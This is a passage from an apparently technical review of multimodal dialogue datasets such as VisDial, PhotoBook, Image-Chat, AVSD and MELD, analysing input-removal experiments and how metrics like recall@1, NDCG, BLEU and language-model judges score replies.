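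Both figures are far below the 38% of questions that contain a pronoun, because many pronouns, like the "it" in "Is it sunny?", don't refer back to anything. Such questions about the weather are among the most common in VisDial. In other cases the photograph makes the reference clear, as when a question uses "he" and the only person shown is a boy.

### Scores with and without the history

Agarwal and colleagues then compared models with and without history. They adapted a network that won a 2019 competition in answering single questions about pictures. One version received only the photograph and the current question, and four others also received the history, each in a different way. They tested all the versions on VisDial's validation set, which is held out from training, and on VisDialConv, a subset built from the 97 questions that workers said needed history. The table gives NDCG, in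 percent, for the version without history and the best of the four versions with it. Some versions had extra training on the human relevance ratings that NDCG uses.

| Test questions | Extra training on ratings | Photograph only | Best with history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full validation set | No | 59.94 | 62.44 | 2.50 |
| Full validation set | Yes | 70.82 | 72.22 | 1.40 |
| VisDialConv | No | 52.07 | 55.48 | 3.41 |
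| VisDialConv | Yes | 58.65 | 62.92 | 4.27 |

History helps more on the questions that people said needed it, and the difference is clearest after the extra training. The gains are still modest, and taking the best of four versions makes them look larger. On the full set, the version that simply joined the history to the question scored 70.81 after the extra training, which is no better than using no history.

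VisDialConv's recall scores evidently cover all ten rounds of its 97 conversations, including hundreds of questions that nobody had picked out as needing history. The recall@1 of 41.65% without history matches 404 correct answers out of 970, while no whole number out of 97 gives that percentage. Recall@1 rises to 48.35% with history, but this apparently larger benefit is not specific to the 97 questions picked out as needing history. Only the NDCG scores are limited to those questions.

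Kim and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of conversation history to test how far back it remains useful. Recall@1 was 47.18% with the photograph only, 49.07% with the caption and the latest round added, 50.61% with the caption and the latest five rounds, and 50.87% with the full history. Rounds more than five back therefore added about a quarter of a percentage point. Even if that whole gain came from the last four questions in each conversation, the only ones with rounds that far back, it would average about 0.65 points across them.

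Newer models would probably use the history better than these did, but the human counts wouldn't change because they describe the questions. VisDial dialogues have ten rounds, but for the most part, answering the questions doesn't require keeping track of all ten.

### What models took from the history instead

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version of the model with the history but no photograph. Its recall@1 was 45.21%, almost the same as the 45.95% of the version with the photograph but no history, even though people could answer only two questions in 200 from the history alone.

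The likely explanation is phrasing, as the workers in Das and colleagues' study had suggested. Someone who has written "yes it is" three times will probably write it again. A model that has seen those answers can choose "yes it is" over "yes", and so match the exact reference answer when a yes is right. The two versions differ clearly on NDCG, which also gives credit for other acceptable wordings, scoring 51.67 without the photograph and 59.94 with it.

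Qi, Niu and colleagues (2019) found in *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* that the models they examined favored answers about as long as the average earlier answer in the conversation. The team, which won the 2019 Visual Dialog Challenge, argued that a model should use the history to work out what the question means, then answer from the clarified question and the photograph. The part of the model that produces the answer should not receive the history directly. The model could then still work out what "it" refers to, but would find it harder to copy the style of earlier replies.

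Copying can also produce wrong answers. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, an earlier reply mentions "other 3 persons" in the photograph. When the next question is about spectators, the model selects an answer with "3 persons playing", which repeats the phrase but refers to different people. Overall, their model with history ranked the reference answer first on 9.3% of questions where the photograph-only model failed, but it failed on 5.6% where the photograph-only model succeeded, which offset more than half the gain.

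Madureira and Schlangen (2022), in *Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?*, tested whether three VisDial models kept track of what the speakers had established. They turned questions and answers into statements such as "it is sunny", then trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal state after each round, whether the answerer would consider the statement true and whether it had come up yet. On a sample of 94 cases, people got both right 92% of the time. The classifier got both right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four possible combinations.

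For one of the models, Madureira and Schlangen also followed each statement through the whole conversation. A statement should change from private to shared once, in the round that reveals it, and stay shared. The classifier's output followed this pattern for only 38% of statements. Some of these errors may come from the classifier, which can miss information that the model contains. But Madureira and Schlangen suggest that the training data may also be a cause, since training on VisDial does little to teach a model to track what has been shared if most questions can be answered without it.

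### Giving the speakers a reason to build on earlier turns

Schlangen (2019), in *Grounded Agreement Games*, traced the problem to the game VisDial's workers played. The questioner had no purpose beyond imagining a scene, and nothing happened if they imagined it wrongly. The answerer had an easy job and no stake in whether the questioner understood. Because the roles were fixed and the photographs were simple, misunderstandings rarely arose, so the conversations give a model almost no examples from which to learn how to notice and correct them.

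Giving the questioner a goal only partly solves the problem. *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017) describes the game GuessWhat?!, in which both players see a picture and one asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object the other has in mind. Schlangen objects that the answerer, the role researchers usually want a model to play, still has no purpose of its own. A goal also doesn't guarantee that a model will need every input. In the original paper, *GuessWhat?!* (2016), the model that made the final guess did no better when it was given image features in addition to the conversation and the list of objects.

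GuessWhich has a similar weakness. The questioner must pick the right photograph from a set, but starts with a caption of that photograph. *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) drops the caption from its version of the game because the caption leaves little for the conversation to add.

Schlangen proposed agreement games instead. Two players each receive information, which may differ, and can write whatever they like. The game ends when one proposes an answer and the other explicitly accepts it, so each has a reason to make sure they mean the same thing. *MeetUp! A Corpus of Joint Activity Dialogues in a Visual Environment* (Ilinykh, Zarrieß and Schlangen, 2019) describes one such game, in which two people move separately through a set of photographed rooms and try to end up in the same one. Neither can see where the other is. In one dialogue, a player writes "i think i am in a basement", then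 has doubts, and the two compare wood panels and doors until they conclude that they are in different rooms.

The 430 MeetUp! conversations average 13.2 turns, fewer than VisDial's 20, and only 1.43 questions. But each player has to remember what the other has said about their location, and at the end both must signal that they have met.

### PhotoBook

Schlangen also counts PhotoBook, a collection of 2,506 conversations, among the agreement games. In *The PhotoBook Dataset*, Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2019) showed each of two players a page of six similar photographs, such as pictures of a person with a cat. For three of the six, the player had to find out by chatting whether the partner had the same photograph. A game had five pages, and photographs from earlier pages reappeared, so players could reuse descriptions they had already agreed on.

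Players shorten their descriptions of a photograph as the game goes on. They first described one photograph as a boy in a teal shirt holding a bear with a red shirt, and later as "Teal shirt boy?". In a sample of games, descriptions shrank from an average of 10.0 words to 5.7. Players took almost three minutes on the first page and about half that on the fifth, and their accuracy rose. A late description can make little sense to anyone who missed the earlier ones. For example, one pair came to call a photograph of an odd-looking bicycle simply "strange".

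Haber and colleagues then ran their own experiment with inputs removed. A model read a stretch of conversation and had to pick out the photographs under discussion. It was scored by F1, which combines the share of its choices that were right with the share of the right photographs it found. The model scored 65.43 with all its inputs, 64.86 without the earlier descriptions and 45.59 without the photographs.

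Even in a game designed around shared history, removing the history lowered the score by just over half a point. One reason is that the first description of each photograph had no earlier description to build on. Many later descriptions were also clear on their own, such as "the carrot lady" for a woman holding a plastic carrot. The history helped mainly with later mentions, and the model with history correctly identified the "strange" bicycle when the model without it failed.

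The model was also very simple. It condensed all the earlier descriptions of a photograph into one list of numbers and added it to the image features. Both versions got worse as the descriptions got shorter, which suggests that the history held information that neither used. *Refer, Reuse, Reduce* (2020) found a clearer benefit when a model wrote the descriptions itself. A model that used earlier mentions of a photograph wrote more effective descriptions than one that ignored them.

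More recent models can play the whole game, so their own earlier messages affect what happens next. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of identical models play the first three pages of 50 PhotoBook games and compared them with human pairs. Newer models have since replaced all three models they tested.

| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
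|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.62 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.52 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.62 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 came within two points of the human score, but it used more than twice as many words and was slower than people to settle on shared descriptions. Part of its score may have come from copying its partner's guesses, since it did noticeably better in games where both players had the same correct answers, while people gained almost nothing from this. Instructions to be more concise brought the models closer to the human pattern, so some of the wordiness came from the prompts.

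PhotoBook shows that longer conversations would fix the first of Sundar and Heck's three limits only if earlier turns changed what later words mean, as they did for the pair who could say "strange" and both think of the same bicycle. Extending Image-Chat from three turns to twenty would add little if people could still understand the twentieth turn from the photograph alone.

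## Photo chat, video and long-conversation datasets with an input removed

Shuster and colleagues tested TransResNet on Image-Chat with every combination of its three inputs and scored each turn separately. Removing the photograph lowered recall@1 by 35.7 points on the first turn but only 1.7 on the third. The table gives recall@1 in percent, with 100 candidates.

| Inputs | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
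|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 37.6 | 28.1 | 20.7 |
| Style trait | 18.3 | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| History | 1.0 | 33.7 | 32.3 |
| Trait and history | 18.3 | 45.4 | 43.1 |
| Photograph and history | 37.6 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| Photograph and trait | 54.0 | 41.1 | 35.2 |
| All three | 54.0 | 51.9 | 44.8 |

A model given only the dialogue history scores 1.0% on turn 1, the same as guessing, because nobody has spoken yet. By turn 3 it scores 32.3%, while a model given only the photograph falls from 37.6% to 20.7%. A model given all three inputs scores 44.8%.

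This is probably because the opening remark is usually about the photograph. If someone says they would jump into that waterfall, a model can pick out the reply about water without the photograph. The wrong candidate replies make this easier because they are chosen at random from conversations about other photographs.

Shuster and colleagues' other model, which writes its own replies, shows the same pattern. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording a reply reproduces in the same order. The photograph raised this score by 3.3 points on turn 1 and by 0.1 on each later turn.

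Sundar and Heck reprint the recall figures and correctly conclude that removing inputs makes the model worse at finding the right reply. By turn 3, however, the size of the drop depends greatly on which input is removed. Removing the style trait lowers recall by 12.2 points, removing the history by 9.6 and removing the photograph by 1.7. The trait is a single word that stays the same throughout. Its large effect is weak evidence about real personalities, because the workers saw the same word and wrote to fit it.

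### Extending the trend past the third turn

Three turns are too few to establish how the photograph's contribution would change in a longer conversation. If it kept shrinking at this rate, it would be close to zero by the fifth turn, and a longer Image-Chat would test little more than text conversation. Turn 1 also isn't really comparable with the others, because there is no earlier dialogue and the photograph is bound to look important. Most of the fall from 35.7 to 6.5 points therefore comes from the addition of the first remark.

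Between the two remaining turns, the photograph's contribution falls from 6.5 to 1.7 points, but the history's also falls slightly, from 10.8 to 9.6. The model may simply be worse at third turns, which make up at most 24% of its training utterances. In a longer chat, people might also return to the picture once they had nothing more to say about the first remark, as VisDial's speakers do when they change topic about every two rounds.

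How much the photograph helps also depends on the image encoder. With an older encoder, trained to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, TransResNet scored 41.3% on turn 3 with all its inputs, lower than the 43.1% it scored without the photograph. With a newer encoder, trained on Instagram pictures, it scored 1.7 points higher with the photograph than without it, on the same photographs and conversations.

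### Missing, redundant and ignored channels

Suppose a model mistakes a sarcastic "great" for praise. The dataset may have no audio, so the model could not learn from tone of voice. It may have audio but also text that makes the sarcasm obvious, so the model never needed tone of voice. Or it may have audio that the model needed but did not learn to use.

Removing an input can't reveal the missing sound, because there is no sound to remove. It can show that a model's score doesn't depend on a channel, but not whether the channel is redundant or the model doesn't use it, because the score hardly changes in either case.

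It takes another comparison to tell whether the input adds little information or the model fails to use it. One option is to test people with and without the input, which showed that VisDial's photographs were more informative than the model's scores suggested. Another is to check whether the same model benefits from that type of input on other material.

A large fall in the score is easier to interpret because it usually means the model was using the removed input. But if the model was never trained without that input, some of the fall may occur because its absence is unfamiliar. Alamri and colleagues avoided this problem with AVSD by training a separate network for each combination of inputs.

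### Video and sound in AVSD

Alamri and colleagues' network had a recall@1 of 32.8% when given only the question and the conversation history. Adding the video raised it to 36.2%. Adding the sound as well did not improve it further (35.7%), even though more than half the conversations include a question about sound.

Alamri and colleagues looked separately at questions with words such as "hear", "music" and "talk". With only the question, a network gave the reference answer a mean rank of 6.91. Adding sound improved this to 6.69, but adding video improved it to 6.52, so video helped more than sound on questions about sound. A moving mouth or a television gives some clue, but neither shows whether music is playing. A person would need the sound to answer such questions, so the network was probably failing to use it.

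The history in these tests also began with a script, a short written account of the events that the people in the video had acted out. Adding the script alone to the question raised this network's recall@1 by less than one point. Later systems gained far more from such descriptions.

In 2019 AVSD was part of the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a recurring competition in which teams build systems for set conversational tasks. In the AVSD task, systems had to write their answers. *Bridging Text and Video* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning system, which was built on the language model GPT-2. The table gives its results with different inputs. CIDEr compares an answer's wording with six human answers, giving more weight to distinctive words. The human ratings run from 1 to 5.

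| Inputs besides the question and history | CIDEr | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Script and summary | 1.231 | 3.934 |
| Script, summary, video and sound | 1.226 | 3.895 |
| Video and sound | 1.022 | Not rated |

The version given neither video nor audio got the highest human rating of any entry, and the human answers averaged 4.000. Training the model to also predict the next stretch of video raised the CIDEr score with all inputs to 1.240, still almost the same as without video. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), the organizers' report, calls the results of text-only and multimodal systems "almost comparable".

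In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the script already contains most of the answer to the tenth question. The script says that a woman climbs on a chair and starts doing something with the ceiling light. The question asks what she is doing, and the reference answer is that she is standing on a stool doing something with the ceiling light.

The summary reveals even more, because the questioner wrote it after all ten answers. A system that reads it before answering the first question has an account of what the questioner learned from the whole conversation, which no assistant could have in real use.

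Shah, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog and Reasoning*, acknowledge that some descriptions contained parts of the answers, which made it unnecessary to watch or listen to the video. They helped organize the next AVSD contest, in which systems did not receive the descriptions at test time and had to mark the stretch of video that supported each answer.

On an earlier test set, Shah and colleagues' system reached a CIDEr of 1.079 without descriptions, close to the 1.094 of that contest's winner, which had them. The descriptions did help with training, where a "student" model without them learned to imitate the output of a "teacher" model that read them.

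Video helps when no description can replace it. *VX2TEXT* (2021) describes a system that turns a video into words before answering. It picks the 12 most likely labels from a list of 400 actions and the six most likely from 527 kinds of sound, then gives them to a language model with the question and dialogue history. In AVSD, adding the video clearly improved the answers on every measure. The system's CIDEr score was 1.357 without the caption and 1.605 with it, so the caption contained useful facts that the labels missed. These scores are on a different scale from the contest's.

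AVSD therefore contains questions that need the video, but for several years the standard test included text that answered many of them. A small gain from adding video in that period is poor evidence of how useful the recordings are.

Of the earlier rounds of conversation, only the most recent mattered much. Li and colleagues got a CIDEr of 1.182 with no earlier rounds, 1.305 with one and 1.294 with nine. Shah and colleagues cut the history to the previous question as part of tuning their system. But Li and colleagues' model also had the summary, which could have supplied whatever the older rounds contained.

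### Faces and voices in MELD

The sound and pictures in MELD show the speakers themselves, rather than what they are talking about, as in AVSD. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) labels each of some 13,000 utterances from the television comedy *Friends* with one of seven emotions, such as joy, anger or neutral. A model has to name the emotion but not reply, so the test measures how well it understands a speaker.

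*Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning* (2025) and *MVFA* (2026) report later tests on MELD with inputs removed. The table gives weighted F1 in percent, which is the average of each emotion's F1, weighted by how common that emotion is. A dash marks a combination with no reported score.

| Work | Text | Text and sound | Text and video | All three |
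|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poria and colleagues | 57.0 | 60.3 | – | – |
| *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning* | 57.9 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| *MVFA* | – | 65.8 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

In the 2018 and 2025 results, adding sound to text raises the score by three or four points. Adding both sound and video raises it by 6.4 points in the 2025 results. The MVFA model's score drops by about a quarter of a point without video, 0.4 points without sound and more than 30 points without text.

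It would be easy to conclude from the MVFA figures that faces and voices in *Friends* add almost nothing to the words. But the model may just be bad at using them. Without text, it labels 47.2% of utterances correctly and has a weighted F1 of 35.4. A program that answered "neutral" every time would do about as well, because 1,256 of the 2,610 test utterances are neutral:

accuracy = 1,256 / 2,610 ≈ 48.1%

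F1 for "neutral" = 2 × 0.481 × 1 / (0.481 + 1) ≈ 0.650

weighted F1 ≈ 0.481 × 0.650 ≈ 31.3%

The 2025 model, also without text, has a weighted F1 of 48.2. The clips therefore contain emotional information that the MVFA model misses when text is removed. MVFA uses text to guide how it combines the other channels, which may be why it does so badly without it.

Scores for video alone vary even more. *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2025) reports 37.8, and the other 2025 work reports 41.8. *Masked Graph Learning with Recurrent Alignment for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2024) reports 60.5, only slightly below its 61.8 for text alone. All three use the same dataset, so most of this spread must come from the models.

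Video is hard to use partly because the speaker's face is difficult to find when several people are in the shot, which is why Poria and colleagues left video out of their first models. In *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations*, a component that relates lip movements to sound raised the video-only score from 33.4 to 37.8.

There is also some evidence from human annotators. An earlier project had labeled the same show's dialogue from transcripts alone, and Poria and colleagues had annotators label it again while watching the clips. "This guy fell asleep!" was labeled as an unspecified emotion from the transcript, but as anger when annotators could see the speaker's face and hear the raised voice.

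Agreement between annotators rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than a proper removal test would give, because the annotators also changed, from five online workers per utterance to three trained graduate students. Still, it fits the view that text alone leaves some emotions unclear.

### Models that take in sound directly

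Newer "omni" models accept text, images, video and sound. *OmniEval* (2025) tests several of them on questions about videos and compares recorded speech with subtitles. This comparison is another way to tell whether a channel is redundant or the model uses it badly, since subtitles supply the words without requiring the model to process the audio.

| Model | Video only | Video and subtitles | Video and sound |
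|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0 | 64.4 | 61.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 41.1 | 54.9 | 27.8 |

MiniCPM-o 2.6 scores higher without sound than with it (first and last columns), but subtitles raise its score by almost 14 points. The speech therefore contained information that the model needed but couldn't use in spoken form. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got most of the same benefit from the sound itself.

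*HumanSense* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on harder social judgments, such as how well people in a video get on and what their relationship is. Adding sound improved its results considerably, and adding a transcript as well made little difference. Whether a model can use voices appears to depend on the model, and these small open models are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

*When Audio and Video Mislead* (2026) tests the three models in the table again, on MELD and on IEMOCAP, a set of conversations between actors. The test keeps the transcript and up to ten preceding utterances the same while withholding the sound and video or changing their source. Changing the source can reveal more than removing them, because a model that uses the audio at all should change some of its answers when given a voice from another clip, even where the transcript would have been enough.

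The dialogue history can also make an input redundant, particularly under replay scoring. For *OmniDialog* (Razzhigaev, Kurkin and colleagues, 2024), annotators wrote more than 4,000 multiple-choice dialogues about facts, pictures and recordings. On dialogues about a single picture, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.7% with the picture and 26.6% without it, the same as random guessing, so those questions clearly needed the picture. The drop may be slightly exaggerated, because every question offered an option such as "can't answer", which a model without the picture could sensibly choose.

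The results were very different for dialogues about recordings. LLaVA-1.6-34B, which can't process audio, scored between 65.7% and 72.4% on the three types, while Qwen2-Audio, which can, scored between 49.6% and 55.9%. Random guessing would score below 20%. LLaVA has a stronger language model, but Razzhigaev and colleagues also point to the correct earlier answers in the dialogue history. If the first question is which animal is howling, the history for the second includes the answer "a wolf", so a model can say where wolves live without processing the recording. They thought the results might change if each model had to continue from its own answers, but didn't test this.

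### Images in LoCoMo

In *Mem-Gallery*, Bei, Wei and colleagues (2026) count an average of 3.35 images per LoCoMo session, which comes to about 90 per conversation in the current release. They found "marginal or inconsistent gains" when they gave several memory systems these images as well as the text. They conclude that a system can answer most of LoCoMo's questions from text alone.

Redundancy explains the LoCoMo result better than the other possibility, that the memory systems were bad at using images. The result alone fits both explanations, but images helped much more when Bei and colleagues tested representative systems on their own dataset, Mem-Gallery, so the systems could use images when the questions required them. However, Bei and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older dataset fell short.

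The finding covers LoCoMo's questions about past conversations, which most researchers use. Scores on these questions mainly measure how well a system remembers text, even though the conversations contain images. The finding doesn't cover the separate task of writing a reply that fits a shared image, where the picture could matter much more.

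## Whether the scores reward good replies

Removing the photograph in an experiment can reveal only effects that the score measures. If a model gets most of its points by predicting how someone phrases a "no", its score may drop only slightly without the photograph.

### One right answer among thirteen

Recall@1 and MRR count a correct reply as a mistake whenever the recorded speaker worded it differently. *Ensemble of MRR and NDCG models for Visual Dialog* (Schwartz, 2021) includes a VisDial conversation in which someone asks what a nightstand is made of. The human's answer begins with "Can't tell" and ends with "cloth". A model that ranked just "cloth" first would score zero on recall@1 for that question, although it had named the same material.

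VisDial's lists make such near misses common, because half the candidates are answers to similar questions. In *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue*, Massiceti and colleagues found that, on the validation questions people had rated, an average of 12.8 of the 100 candidates, including the reference answer, were acceptable to at least one judge.

Suppose a model sees the photograph perfectly but has no idea how the speaker likes to phrase things. On a question with 13 acceptable answers, it would rank those 13 first, in random order:

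expected recall@1 = 1/13 ≈ 7.7%

expected reciprocal rank = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/13) / 13 ≈ 0.24

The method that ignores the photograph ranks the reference answer first on 16.2% of questions. The comparison with a model that sees perfectly is rough, because some questions have only a few acceptable answers and would be easier for that model. Still, a high recall@1 on VisDial requires guessing well how a person worded their answer.

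### Training a model on the ratings

NDCG deals with this by crediting every candidate that the judges accepted. VisDial's creators released ratings for 2,000 training questions, about 0.16% of the training set. Researchers soon found that a little extra training on these ratings raised NDCG sharply but lowered MRR. Agarwal and colleagues report the first two rows below in *History for Visual Dialog*, and Schwartz lists the scores for *Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog* (2019). All figures are percentages.

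| Model | Test questions | NDCG before | NDCG after | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *History for Visual Dialog* | Validation | 60.27 | 72.22 | 64.33 | 42.38 |
| Single version of the 2019 challenge winner | Validation | 55.86 | 67.90 | 64.42 | 51.92 |
| *Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog* | Test | 63.87 | 74.47 | 67.50 | 50.74 |

In the first row, recall@1 fell from 51.12% to 26.94%. *SeqDialN* (2020) reports the same kind of drop in another family of models, and a way to reduce it by reweighting the ratings.

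Agarwal and colleagues found that their model had drifted toward safe answers after the extra training. On the 97 questions that people said needed the history, it ranked "I cannot tell", "I can't tell" or "Not sure" first 13 times (13%). "Can't tell" makes up about 1.2% of the answers in VisDial's training data. These 97 questions may be harder than usual, but the model was given the history that was supposed to make them answerable.

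Vague answers score well because judges rate each candidate separately and can accept "can't tell" for almost any question that leaves some room for doubt. For example, if the question is how old a man in a photograph is and the recorded answer is "about 40", the judges might give "can't tell" and "not sure" a relevance of 0.8 each, "about 40" 0.4, and everything else 0. Three candidates have nonzero relevance, so only the top three places count toward NDCG.

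One model ranks "about 40" first, followed by two other ages. A second model ranks "can't tell" first, "not sure" second, a wrong age third and "about 40" tenth.

ideal DCG = 0.8/1 + 0.8/1.585 + 0.4/2 ≈ 1.505

specific model: NDCG = 0.4 / 1.505 ≈ 0.27, reciprocal rank = 1

vague model: NDCG = (0.8 + 0.505) / 1.505 ≈ 0.87, reciprocal rank = 0.1

"Can't tell" may well be a more honest answer than an estimate of a stranger's age. But neither score measures whether the person asking has learned anything, and training on the ratings doesn't reward a model for risking an estimate.

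The choice of score also decided who won. The 2019 Visual Dialog Challenge picked its winners on NDCG. In 2020 it used both NDCG and MRR, and Schwartz won by merging two kinds of model. His method puts at the top about five candidates that models trained for MRR rank as likely to be the human's answer. A model trained on the ratings then largely determines the order of the rest. The merged ranking had an MRR of 70.41 and an NDCG of 72.16, close to the best scores from specialized models, 71.24 and 75.35.

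That eases the conflict in the scores, but in a conversation the system gives only one reply, and here the models trained for MRR choose it. Much of the improvement in NDCG comes from better ordering of answers the user would never hear.

### Errors in the ratings

Some of the fall in MRR comes from mistakes in the ratings. Agarwal and colleagues found that the human answer had a relevance of zero for 417 of the 2,000 rated training questions (20.85%) and 186 of the 2,064 validation questions (9.01%). They blame errors by both the people who wrote the answers and those who rated them. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* reports almost the same percentages but assigns them to the opposite sets. No whole number of questions out of 2,000 gives 9.01%, so that figure must belong to the validation set.

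Ratings of the reference answers also come in steps of 0.5 in the training set but 0.2 in the validation set, so models learn from coarser ratings than the ones used to score them. These steps would fit two judges per answer in the training set and five in the validation set, but *Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog* describes four.

To see how much the errors mattered, Agarwal and colleagues changed the rating of every reference answer in the training set to 1 and retrained the model, leaving the validation ratings unchanged. MRR rose from 42.38 to 46.92, while NDCG hardly changed, at 72.18. The correction recovered about a fifth of the 22 points of MRR lost in the extra training. Ratings of the other 99 candidates may contain errors too, but most of the loss probably reflects a real difference in which answers the two scores reward.

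### Image-Chat's near-parity with people

Image-Chat's wrong candidates are chosen at random, so its lists contain fewer acceptable answers than VisDial's. This makes recall@1 a fairer but easier test, because a model seldom has to reject a reply that is on topic but wrong. The task still isn't trivial, since ranking candidates by the words they share with the previous message picks the right reply only 2.15% of the time.

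Shuster and colleagues also used human evaluators. They collected three-turn conversations about 500 photographs from outside the dataset. At each turn, evaluators saw the photograph, the conversation so far, the style trait and two possible next lines, one by a person and one by TransResNet. They chose the more engaging line without knowing which was which.

Human judges preferred the model's line to a person's 47.7% of the time, which is significantly below 50% given the large number of comparisons. On the first turn alone the figure was 49.4%, which is not significantly different from a tie. A version with the weaker image encoder clearly lost to people on that turn. It also had a lower recall@1, so in this one comparison the model with the higher ranking score also did better with human judges.

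The result shows that, for a single turn, a well-chosen existing line can interest a reader about as much as a newly written one. But TransResNet reuses sentences that people wrote about other photographs, so the evaluators were comparing one human line with another. The new lines came from online workers playing an assigned trait, and are easier to match than what friends would say about a picture that one of them took.

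The evaluators also never saw the model follow up on its own remarks, because people had written all the earlier turns. With Sundar and Heck, the model gave the same retort three times in eleven turns. Evaluators might have preferred that retort all three times if each comparison had come with a different human-written history. Shuster and colleagues do print one eleven-turn chat in which the model keeps up a story about climbing a mountain, and they leave longer chats to future work.

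An engaging reply may also fail to respond to what was said. The researchers tested the same model, without further training, on *Image Grounded Conversations*, an older test in which the model has to answer a question about a photograph. On a scale from 1 to 3, raters gave people's answers an average of 2.55 and the model's between 1.55 and 1.61, depending on the trait. Shuster and colleagues express this as 62.9% of the human rating, but a model that got the lowest possible mark every time would reach 39%. When someone asked how a set of Easter eggs had been made, the model gave a lively reply that didn't answer the question. It wrote "OHMYGOSH EASTER EGG HUNT!" and said it wanted to hunt for eggs too.

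### Scoring the replies that models write

Users need a model that produces good replies, and ranking a fixed list tests that only indirectly. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* therefore has VisDial models write their answers and compares each with a set of acceptable ones. Human ratings exist for only a small part of VisDial, and Massiceti and colleagues estimated that rating the rest would cost more than $500,000. They built the remaining answer sets automatically from the candidates that correlate most strongly with the reference answer.

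RvA, the model behind the 2019 winning entry, was best on every ranking score. But under the new method, an older model called HCIAE wrote answers that matched the sets of acceptable answers better on nearly every measure. On METEOR, which compares wording and allows for some variation, HCIAE scored 0.68 and RvA 0.53.

Part of that difference may come from how the models generate answers. A third model scored 0.48 with the ordinary method and 0.71 with beam search, which builds several partial answers at once and picks the most likely one. The model had the same training and the same information about the photographs in both cases, yet the gain was larger than the gap between HCIAE and RvA.

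Workers who checked the automatic sets of acceptable answers accepted 71% of them, compared with 81% for the sets based on human ratings. The human sets include any candidate that even one judge accepted, and they give doubtful candidates full credit. "Can't tell" will often be one of these, so the revised evaluation is likely to reward vague answers, as NDCG does.

Other datasets compare a written reply with only one reference. *An Analysis of State-of-the-Art Models for Situated Interactive MultiModal Conversations (SIMMC)* (Kottur, Crook and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that scored shopping assistants by BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words. In one conversation where the correct price was $48.00, the winning system gave $135.99 and the runner-up gave $82.81, both in fluent sentences.

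A score based on word overlap can rank a reply with the wrong price above one with the right price. If the reference is "The price is $48.00", then "The price is $135.99" repeats three of its four words, while "It costs $48.00" repeats one. Kottur and colleagues found that most of the systems failed to give correct prices and dimensions, and called for better links to the product catalog.

The contest also scored how well systems ranked candidate replies, and a different team won. The winner at writing replies had a BLEU-4 of 0.128 and an MRR of 0.381, while the winner at ranking had 0.108 and 0.673. This difference may come from training rather than a flaw in the scores, since only the ranking winner trained a model specifically to rank. The other team picked the candidate most similar to the reply its model had written.

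Overlap scores can also change little when a model is given more information. On Image-Chat, the version of TransResNet that writes its own replies had a ROUGE-L of 21.0 when Shuster and colleagues gave it only the style trait, which rose to 24.3 when they added the photograph and dialogue history. For the version that ranks candidate replies, the same additions raised recall@1 from 16.9% to 50.3%.

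### Replies that include pictures

MM-Relevance, the CLIP-based score that Feng and colleagues use for MMDialog, also handles replies with several items. CLIP turns each item, whether a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers. The score then compares the model's reply with the human's item by item, in order. It adds up the similarities, divides the total separately by the number of items in each reply, and combines the two results as in F1.

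Suppose the human posts a sentence and a picture, and the model posts only a sentence, whose similarity to the human's sentence is 0.8. Dividing by the model's one item gives 0.8, and dividing by the human's two gives 0.4. The combined score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.53. If the model posted both items in the opposite order, the method would compare its picture with the human's sentence and its sentence with the human's picture.

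The model Feng and colleagues built to write replies scored 61.85 on this measure but only 11.19 on ROUGE-L. Their model that picks replies from a set of candidates scored 68.91. The main paper gives neither human ratings nor the score of a randomly chosen reply, so it is hard to know whether 61.85 is good. The second model uses CLIP to represent its candidates, which may give it an advantage because the measure also uses CLIP. Feng and colleagues attribute its higher score to better predictions of whether a sentence or a picture should come next.

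### Language models as judges

In newer datasets, a language model grades the replies. For LongMP-Bench, Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare each answer with the reference and score it from 0 to 5. They checked these scores against human ratings of 180 answers. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order.

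| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.64 |
| METEOR | 0.61 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.42 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.36 |

The model judge is clearly the best of these, but the 0.90 was measured on answers to questions about past conversations, such as what someone wore to an event. Most of these questions have one right answer, which the judge can see. The answers also varied widely in quality, with average grades from nearly 0 to above 4.8 depending on the model and type of question. Such large differences make answers easier to rank correctly.

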